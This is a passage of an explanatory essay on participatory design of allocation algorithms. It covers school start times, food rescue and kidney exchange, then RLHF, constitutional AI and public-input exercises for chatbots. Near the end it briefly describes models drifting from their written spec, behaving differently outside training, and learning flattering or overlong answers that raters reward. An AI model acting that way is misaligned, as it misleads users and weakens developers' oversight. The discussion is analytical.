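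The team therefore made the computation easier by replacing Boston's detailed transport costs with a simpler approximation, according to UVA Darden, the University of Virginia business school where Delarue works. They looked for schedules that were "good enough" without badly overrunning the bus budget. The computer could then produce a schedule in tens of seconds, compared with 30 minutes in Boston. It generated a few thousand good schedules from more than a septillion possibilities (a one followed by 24 zeros).

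Officials ticked boxes in a Google spreadsheet to impose constraints, and it returned the best schedules that met them. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), a press release from the operations research society, says officials could see how each choice affected transport costs, community preferences and disruption to existing routines. They never had to write down a weight, but an official who rejected a cheap schedule because it changed too many schools' start times was still making a trade-off, and could see how much it added to transport costs.

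The team's theoretical model of how officials and researchers work together led to the same advice. In the model, when the two groups depend on each other, reducing that dependence speeds up the project more than making either group more productive. The team concluded that a district should invest in better interactive tools before faster algorithms.

By April 2021 the district had decided that every school would start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30. The 50-minute gaps let one bus serve three schools. Staff also wanted nearby elementary schools to finish at the same time so that teachers could train together, and the final schedule aligned many of these schools. The district gave three schools that combine elementary and middle grades an extra year before moving to 9:30.

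SFUSD (2021), the San Francisco Unified School District's announcement of 25 May, lists how far schools would move. The study reports a new schedule for all 133 schools, but 48 of the 127 in this list kept their start times:

| Change in start time | Schools |
|---|---|
| None | 48 |
| Less than 10 minutes | 9 |
| 15 to 30 minutes | 18 |
| 40 to 50 minutes | 37 |
| An hour or more | 15 |

The district expected to save about $3 million a year on transport. The researchers later put the saving at nearly $5.5 million.

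### How San Francisco families judged the new times

In spring 2022, after most of a school year, the district asked families and staff at elementary and combined schools about the new times. The study describes a survey of about 27,000 parents and staff, and INFORMS says a majority approved.

Patel (2023), in *Surprise?*, a student project at Georgia Tech, analyses 6,304 responses, mostly from parents. If 27,000 is the number of people the district invited, about 23 per cent replied, which would fit Patel's range for individual schools, from under 10 to almost 50 per cent. Average satisfaction was 3.26 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral. Reweighting the answers to match the district's students changed the average by at most 0.04, but could not correct for any difference in reply rates between contented and unhappy parents in the same group.

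The average conceals a wide gap:

| Parents whose school got | Average satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Their first choice of time | 4.09 |
| Their second choice | 2.73 |
| Their third choice | 1.84 |

A good process did not make parents accept start times they disliked. Satisfaction fell by about 0.03 points for each minute later that a school moved, which would come to 1.5 points for a 50-minute move. It also varied by ethnic group, from 3.68 among Pacific Islander families to 2.98 among African American families and 2.90 among American Indian and Alaska Native families.

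The survey left out high schools, so it gives no direct evidence about the teenagers the law was meant to help. The press release still says that the redesign improved their well-being. Wider research on sleep makes that plausible, but approval among elementary school families doesn't establish it. SFUSD (2022), the district's page about the survey, said that the times would stay for 2022–23 and that the answers would help the district decide on any changes from 2024–25.

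### What the two cities can and cannot show

It is tempting to credit the spreadsheet for San Francisco's success, and the researchers partly do. Martin and two colleagues later wrote that Boston's plan failed because stakeholders felt excluded. But the plans themselves were very different:

| | Boston, 2017 | San Francisco, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Schools with a new start time | 85% | 62% |
| Schools moved by an hour or more | At least 42% | 12% |
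| Notice before the new times began | About nine months | Twelve weeks |
| Legal requirement to change | No | Yes |
| Schools open as normal beforehand | Yes | No, because of the pandemic |
| Result | Withdrawn after two weeks | In force from August 2021 |

Boston's plan moved 85 per cent of schools, half of them by an hour or more, so at least 42 per cent of all schools moved by that much. San Francisco's smaller changes might have provoked less anger however officials had arrived at them. The tool may deserve some credit for keeping the changes small, since it showed decision-makers the disruption. But 48 San Francisco schools already had a start time that fitted the new pattern, so luck mattered as much as the method.

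Because San Francisco had to comply with the law, its officials had to defend how they chose to comply, whereas Boston's had to defend making any change at all. The pandemic had also already disrupted families' routines, and Delarue called the reopening a chance to "start with a clean slate". With only two cities and at least three large differences between them, nobody can say how much the interactive method contributed.

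The comparison counts against the common explanation that Boston gave families too little notice. Goodman faults Boston for publishing its times only nine months ahead, but San Francisco gave families less than a third of that notice. It is also unclear whether San Francisco's parents had more say over the times. In most descriptions of the spreadsheet, policymakers or district leaders use it, and the large survey of families came after the change. If those descriptions are right, the tool mainly brought district staff's knowledge into the model. Staff could use it to spot a schedule that would cause trouble at a particular school, but it would not give that school's parents a vote.

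San Francisco shows that a large district can use optimization to redesign its start times, save money and keep the new schedule. A fairer test of the method would compare similar districts under the same law, some with an interactive tool and some with a single recommended plan, and would measure disruption as well as approval.

### Replacing the spreadsheet with a conversation

San Francisco still needed three researchers to build its tool. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) tests whether a language model could take over part of that work. A school principal describes a problem in ordinary words. The model turns it into an optimization problem, solves it, proposes a schedule and revises the schedule in response to complaints.

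The researchers used a small version of the San Francisco problem, with ten schools and three possible start times, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 schedules. Other language models played the principals, parents and officials. Each had a hidden formula that scored every schedule, but had to express its preferences as a person might, for example by voicing concern about an earlier start. Because the researchers knew the formulas, they could check whether a conversation had ended on that stakeholder's best schedule.

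In nearly 3,500 conversations, the simulated stakeholders reached their best schedule 65 per cent of the time. When they were limited to a single request, they reached it 17 per cent of the time, even if they tried to mention everything that mattered. Assistants with instructions and tools designed for school scheduling also did better than general chatbots, and in fewer exchanges, though the gap was smaller with newer models.

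The test is easier than a real negotiation because each simulated stakeholder has a fixed formula from the start. A real parent may discover a preference only after seeing a proposal, or change it after hearing from a neighbour. Each conversation also serves only one stakeholder. The principals of Everett Middle School and another school might each get an assistant to produce the best schedule for their own school, but the district can run its buses on only one schedule.

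## Whose preferences AI systems are built to satisfy

In the school-scheduling test, each simulated principal had their own assistant, so nobody had to combine the principals' wishes. 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, needed a single rule that several groups could accept. Shops and caterers offer it surplus food, its staff choose a food pantry, shelter or other organization to receive each donation, and volunteers deliver it. Choosing the nearest organization saves volunteers time, but poorer neighbourhoods lose out because many donors are in wealthier areas. Busy staff often chose what was convenient, and a fifth of the recipient organizations were getting 70 per cent of the donations.

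### Voting on food deliveries in Pittsburgh

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year of work with the charity's donors, recipient organizations, volunteers and staff. The researchers built a separate model of each participant's views and used the models to vote on the participants' behalf, instead of asking the groups to agree on weights.

Each participant first chose one recipient from each of 40 to 50 imaginary pairs, which differed on eight factors such as travel time, local poverty and weeks since the last donation. The researchers then fitted a model to each person's choices by finding the weighted sum that best predicted them. Fifteen participants also wrote a scoring rule by hand and compared it with their model. Ten decided that the model represented them better, and five chose their own rule.

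The two methods could draw different values from the same person. One staff member's handwritten rule favoured poor neighbourhoods, but her choices between pairs gave more weight to travel time, because the pairs reminded her of daily operations. She kept the model learned from her choices. The director of a shelter kept his handwritten rule, although it predicted only 76 per cent of his choices and the learned model predicted 90 per cent. He thought policy should come from principles, and he didn't trust his own case-by-case answers.

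When a donation arrives, every model ranks all the possible recipients, and a *Borda count* combines the rankings. With three recipients, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. If one model ranks them a, b, c and another ranks them b, c, a, then b wins with 3 points, ahead of a with 2 and c with 1.

Participants also proposed how much each group's votes should count, and the researchers averaged the proposals:

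| Group | Share of votes | Models | Share per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 46% | 3 | 15.3% |
| Recipient organizations | 24% | 8 | 3.0% |
| Volunteers | 19% | 6 | 3.2% |
| Donors | 11% | 6 | 1.8% |

One employee therefore had as much influence as eight donors. Thirteen of the 15 people asked gave staff the most votes, because staff see the whole operation, and even the donors put donors last or joint last. Few of the organizations in earlier sections let the people affected decide how much each group should count, as happened here. But the people who eat the food had no vote. Staff at the recipient organizations spoke for them, because the charity had no contact details for them and the researchers considered them too unfamiliar with deliveries to judge the effects on everyone else.

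The split of votes mattered because the charity's staff put much more weight on travel time and the date of the last donation than the other groups did. One volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing this. A staff member learned that volunteers minded driving less than she had assumed, and suspected she had mostly heard from the ones who complained.

Lee and colleagues replayed 1,760 donations from 2018 to compare the combined models with what staff had actually done:

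| | Staff's choices | Combined models |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per recipient organization | 2 | 4 |
| Share of donations going to the less-served half | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The models did better on both fairness and distance, so the charity had not been on the efficient frontier. The gain may not have come from the voting, because a formula written by one employee might also have spread the food more widely just by tracking who had received some recently, and the researchers did not test one. They also assumed in the replay that recipients would accept the food and volunteers would agree to drive it. In the system they designed, a staff member sees the 12 highest-ranked organizations and makes the final choice.

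### Breaking ties between kidney patients

A patient who needs a kidney may have a relative who is willing to donate but incompatible. In a *kidney exchange*, such pairs swap donors. A computer looks for the set of swaps that gives the most transplants, and several sets often tie.

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, broke these ties with weights learned from members of the public recruited on a website for small paid tasks. They asked 100 people which characteristics should and should not affect a patient's priority. Age was mentioned most often, 80 times as a characteristic that should count, though the instructions had used it as an example. The researchers used the top three answers to create eight imaginary patients, each aged 30 or 70, a rare or heavy drinker before diagnosis, and either otherwise healthy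 or in remission from skin cancer.

Another 289 people then chose between all 28 pairs of these patients. The researchers used the 8,092 choices to fit a score p for each patient with the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which

P(i chosen over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

Four of the eight results were:

| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 30, drank rarely, otherwise healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 |
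| Aged 30, drank rarely, past cancer | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| Aged 70, drank rarely, otherwise healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| Aged 70, drank heavily, past cancer | 6.4% | 0.003 |

The first two scores imply that about 81 per cent of people would choose the first patient over the second. As the researchers point out, the scores do not imply that saving the first patient is four times as important. They measure how widely people agree, not how much they care.

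For that reason, the researchers never let the scores reduce the number of transplants. In simulations covering five years, the exchange matched about 62 per cent of pairs with or without the scores. Each kind of patient had roughly the same chance of a match without the scores, but when they were used, the top-scoring patients found a match nearly twice as often as the bottom-scoring ones. Almost all the difference was among pairs whose blood types made them hard to match.

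The researchers also tried nearly equal scores, from 1 down to 0.993, that kept the same order. The results hardly changed, because how ties were broken depended mainly on the order. The sizes of the scores would have mattered a great deal if the exchange had maximized total score. One top patient would then outweigh four from the second row of the table under the original scores (4 × 0.236 = 0.94), while any two patients would outweigh one under the nearly equal scores.

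Every respondent counted equally, and no share of the weighting was reserved for patients, donors or surgeons. Freedman and colleagues presented the weights as a proof of concept and said a real exchange would have to involve all these groups.

### How a language model gets its objective

A kidney exchange scores a short list of patient types. A language model can write any text at all, so its developers need a way to score answers that nobody has seen before. The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Raters read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers then fit a *reward model*, a neural network that gives each answer a number r, so that

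P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

This is the kidney study's formula with e^r in place of p, and has the same form as the model behind discrete choice experiments. But the network computes r using a very large number of adjustable values, none of which stands for "honesty" or "caution", instead of adding up a few named attributes with a weight on each. The developers then train the language model to produce answers with a high r, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

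Developers often combine several scores, which they can do with a weighted sum. Meta trained its Llama 2 models in 2023 with separate scores for helpfulness and safety, and used the safety score alone when a question looked risky or when it fell below a set level. This rule is closer to a minimum requirement than to a weight.

Written principles can replace many of the raters. In *constitutional AI*, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares pairs of answers against a list of principles called a constitution, and developers train on its choices. In the original version, the computer picked a principle at random for each comparison. A value that appeared in three principles therefore came up three times as often as a value that appeared in one, so drafting the list also set unwritten weights. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and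 debate a constitution much more easily than the choices of anonymous raters. That is true of the text, but it does not specify how much of one principle to give up for another.

### What happens when raters disagree

Suppose people ask a chat assistant whether to leave their jobs. Answer A recommends leaving, B sets out both sides, and C declines to advise. Of 100 raters, 60 want direct advice and rank the answers A, B, C. The other 40 are wary of direct advice and rank them B, C, A.

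If 60 of 100 raters always choose A over B and the other 40 always choose B, the reward model scores A higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The gap would be the same if all 100 raters were nearly indifferent and each chose A six times out of ten, so it cannot be used to tell whether raters disagree with one another or are individually unsure.

Training then magnifies the gap. In the standard formula, the odds of giving A instead of B are multiplied by e^(0.41/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the model starts by giving each answer half the time and β is 0.1, the odds become about 58 to 1. The assistant then recommends leaving 98 per cent of the time, so 40 per cent of the raters almost always get the answer they like least.

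Adding C to the comparisons changes the winner:

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: recommends leaving | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B: sets out both sides | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| C: declines to advise | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

B now gets the highest reward, although 60 raters still prefer A to B. The fitted model predicts that about 58 per cent of raters prefer B to A, when only 40 per cent do. When raters compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting rewards predict the right total number of wins for each answer. An answer with a higher reward has more predicted wins, so the rewards rank the answers by average share of wins, as a Borda count does. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in 2023 that ordinary preference training aggregates disagreement in this way. The eight kidney patients also come in the same order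 whether ranked by score or by share of comparisons won.

B may well be the best choice, since nobody ranks it last. But it wins only because C is among the options, even though nobody ranks C first. This resembles rank reversal in the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), and it violates Arrow's condition that the ranking of two options should not depend on a third. Developers can therefore change which answer wins by choosing which answers raters see.

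Pooling also loses information about how much people care. Suppose 70 raters think A is one unit better than B, while 30 think B is ten units better than A. If each rater's choices follow the formula, the 70 pick A about 73 per cent of the time and the 30 almost never do, so A wins 51 per cent of comparisons. If each group's less preferred answer is worth 0, A gives an average benefit of 0.7 and B gives 3, so the pooled comparisons favour A even though it gives less than a quarter of B's benefit. Once a rater picks B almost every time, a stronger preference for B has almost no effect on the data.

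A training method's *distortion* is the worst such ratio it can produce. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang showed in 2025 that the standard method's distortion grows at least in proportion to how sharply raters' choices respond to differences in benefit. With a penalty for drifting, it can grow exponentially or without limit, depending on which pairs raters see. An alternative method looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats in head-to-head votes. Its distortion is about half the standard method's minimum, and no method can guarantee a lower distortion from such comparisons. These results are worst cases, not measurements of real assistants. They also assume that one person's units can be compared with another's, which Harsanyi's theorem does not justify.

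Choosing raters more carefully can make them more representative, but it doesn't resolve their disagreements. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) replaces whoever signs up with panels drawn by lottery, using quotas to match the population. The paper acknowledges that demographic quotas are imperfect proxies for values. In the job example, even a perfectly representative panel would still be split 60 to 40, and the developers would have to decide how to handle that split.

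### Asking the public for principles

In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into a constitution and trained a small experimental model on it. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), this model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* says it performed as well or better, but points out that principles chosen by most participants would govern the model for everyone, including users who had voted against them. Anthropic kept its own constitution for its products, but added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, when it released Claude 3 in 2024.

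OpenAI first funded 10 teams across 12 countries through its Democratic Inputs grant programme, according to *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026). The teams found that public opinion shifted often, and that it was hard to recruit participants without bias or to combine opinions on polarizing subjects. OpenAI then formed a team to collect public input and use it in training. The paper also warns that one person can vote under many names if organizers don't check identities.

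OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the public's views with the Model Spec, the document in which the company sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 questions on which reasonable people might disagree, and explained their rankings. An OpenAI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec.

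The participants agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time. This figure offers limited reassurance because it measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec, and OpenAI had already trained that model on data about human preferences. OpenAI acknowledges that a different model might read the Spec differently. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

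Researchers and an automated system turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which then went through OpenAI's internal review. A software vendor's summary, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), gives some of the results:

| What participants favoured | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| Clearer permission for political content aimed at a broad audience, whatever the party or politician | Adopted as a clarification |
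| More political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted, because of the risk of large-scale targeting |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred, though in line with the company's stated intentions, until it had better safeguards |

OpenAI had participants judge specific answers, which avoided Boston's mistake of asking about abstract aims. But OpenAI then drew general rules from their choices and did not check the final wording with them.

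Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, went back to the same participants' answers to find out why they had preferred some responses to others. Participants had rated possible criteria for each question from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and could add criteria of their own. After cleaning, about 15,000 criteria for 986 questions remained. An answer's score is the sum, over the criteria it meets, of

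average rating × (number of people who rated it)^¼

divided by the highest score achievable. The fourth root gives more weight to criteria that more people rated, but not much more. If 16 people give a criterion an average of 5, it counts for 5 × 2 = 10. A criterion that one participant added and rated 10 also counts for 10, because only its author rated it. If half the raters give +10 and half give −10, the criterion counts for nothing, just as if nobody cared about it.

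Hitzig and colleagues also published a shorter list of up to four compatible criteria for each question, and acknowledge that it often reflects the participants' dominant views. For the question of whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, participants on average favoured both taking a clear side and presenting both sides, but the shorter list kept only the latter.

In a follow-up with 982 people and 140 of the questions, the scores predicted an individual's choice between two answers a little over 60 per cent of the time and matched the crowd's overall order for about 75 per cent of pairs. The method therefore describes the average participant better than any particular one, as expected with pooled data. OpenAI published the criteria as a tool for studying disagreement and comparing models, and did not report training a model on them.

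OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that many changes to the Spec since 2024 have come from public feedback. Any OpenAI employee can propose a change, and a group of staff from across the company approves the final version. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* concludes that developers have explored public input but do not seem to have adopted it in any meaningful way. The record since 2023 mostly supports this. People outside the companies have supplied proposals, rankings and criticism, but Anthropic and OpenAI have kept the final decision in every exercise described here.

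The Pittsburgh method could in principle go further. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests that different contributors could each supply a component model, and that a Borda count could combine the models' rankings of the options. But the researchers assembled and ran all their test systems themselves, so they did not test shared control.

### How far the comparison with organs and schools holds

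A patient waiting for a lung transplant can work out how many points they would lose for 1,000 miles of distance and how much extra urgency would make up for it. Nobody can calculate a similar trade-off between a chatbot's caution and its helpfulness. OpenAI's Model Spec has something like a strict priority order. Hard rules, which neither users nor the businesses that build on the model can override, come first, followed by defaults, which people can change. Within a level, though, the Spec often lists considerations to balance without giving numbers. OpenAI calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation", and the weights that affect an answer come from training.

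An analyst can still estimate the weights from behaviour, as Stewart and colleagues did for the old rules for allocating donor lungs. That analysis used three or four attributes, all recorded in a database. The criteria in *CoVal* make something similar possible for chatbots, but they differ from one question to the next, and a person or a model has to judge whether each answer meets them. Weights estimated from questions about careers may be a poor guide to the weights for questions about elections.

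Chatbot users, who live in many countries, also have no shared body like the kidney committee to represent them, and OpenAI's survey left out anyone who could not read English. But AI developers have one advantage over transplant committees. A donor kidney can go to only one patient, while an assistant can give blunt advice to one user and a cautious summary to another. If each user can choose a style, the 60 raters and the 40 in the earlier example don't need to compromise. OpenAI offers such settings and suggests it might one day have several sets of defaults reflecting different values.

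Personal settings can't settle disputes over answers that affect other people, such as help with a weapon or with political messages aimed at particular voters. These cases most resemble organ allocation, because one rule has to apply to everyone. The public also has the least influence over them, since OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt proposed changes to rules that are higher in the Spec's hierarchy. There are good safety reasons for this, but it means that public input has the most influence on questions that users could have settled for themselves.

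The other important difference is that a language model may not follow its Spec, whereas a transplant computer ranks patients exactly as its formula says, even if staff then skip some of them. OpenAI explains that training can lag behind the text or accidentally teach something that contradicts it, and that no training covers every situation. It adds that a model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. In March 2026 the company released a set of tests that checks its models against as many statements in the Spec as possible. A group that wins a change in the wording would need tests like these to find out whether the model's behavior had changed. Similarly, the points for type O lung patients looked adequate in 2023 until the first monitoring report.

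### When the score changes behaviour

US hospitals used short-term heart pumps more often after the 2018 transplant tiers gave priority to patients who had them. According to *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*, the share of waiting patients with one such device, the balloon pump, rose from 7.0 to 24.9 per cent. Some of these patients may have needed the pump for medical reasons. But it can cause bleeding and reduce the blood supply to other organs, so a doctor who uses one to gain priority for a patient puts that patient at risk.

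Other known rules have similar effects. Within a tier, patients who have waited longer get priority, which gives hospitals a reason to list people early. This does not help patients who deteriorate fast, and among the most urgent patients, nearly 14 per cent of deaths on the waiting list happen within a week of listing. Regulators also rate hospitals on how many recipients survive for a year, using data periods that close in April and October. Transplants and acceptance rates rise slightly in May, which is consistent with hospitals postponing risky operations until a new period begins, but according to the paper, many other factors affect these numbers.

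Training a language model puts similar pressure on its answers. Doctors had to notice the rule and decide how to respond, whereas training adjusts a model towards whatever earns a high reward, even if no one intends the result. If raters tend to prefer long or flattering answers, the model will produce more of them, whether or not they help. In their own data, for example, Hitzig and colleagues found that participants had written so many criteria for some questions that only an overly long answer could meet them all.

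The heart paper recommends relying less on facts that doctors control, and using random audits with penalties for treatment that a doctor can't justify. It reports that allocation out of sequence fell from 20 per cent in 2024 to 9 per cent by early 2026, after federal officials began to look into it, which suggests that scrutiny can work. The first recommendation is hard to apply to a language model, because the model produces every feature of its answer. Audits are easier to apply, provided that developers keep the audit questions out of training, because training on them would make the audit part of the score that the model is trained to raise.

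### Developers' principles and public input

OpenAI argues that a more capable model would still need written rules, because intelligence does not determine which trade-offs to make. If the only rule were to be helpful and safe, the model would decide what that meant and the public would have nothing specific to debate. Published rules also let people tell whether a strange answer is a mistake or follows a policy. These are good arguments for writing principles down, but they don't show that the developer should write them.

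A better argument for developers is that they can see risks that an individual rater can't. Someone who judges a single persuasive message has no reason to consider the effect of a million of them. Majorities can also be wrong. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) points out that they have often endorsed discriminatory rules, and distinguishes the legitimacy of a process from the quality of the norms it produces. The paper adds that a model "aligned to aggregate preference" really reflects whichever raters the developer's budget covered. That is a fair criticism of ordinary preference training, which also has no democratic mandate, but it has less force against a carefully recruited panel that has time to deliberate.

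Developers also have their own interests. One of the three goals at the start of the Model Spec is to "maintain OpenAI's license to operate". In the 2025 exercise, OpenAI chose the questions, generated the answers, interpreted the rankings and decided which changes to make. It deserves credit for publishing the data and naming proposals it rejected. The OPTN's board overrode its lung committee too, but with recorded votes, public comment and an expiry date. OpenAI's account of the exercise mentions no comparable safeguards.

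Public input can also correct mistakes about what people want, as staff at the Pittsburgh charity found when they saw the volunteers' models. It is most useful on what people experience directly, such as tone, bluntness and when an assistant should offer an opinion. It is less reliable on risks that appear only at scale, because participants usually judge one answer at a time.

Tailored political content is an example of the second kind. Participants favoured more of it, but OpenAI refused because of a risk the survey had not asked participants to consider. The company could have described that risk to the same people and asked them again. Their answers would have shown whether they disagreed with OpenAI's judgment or had not thought about the risk.
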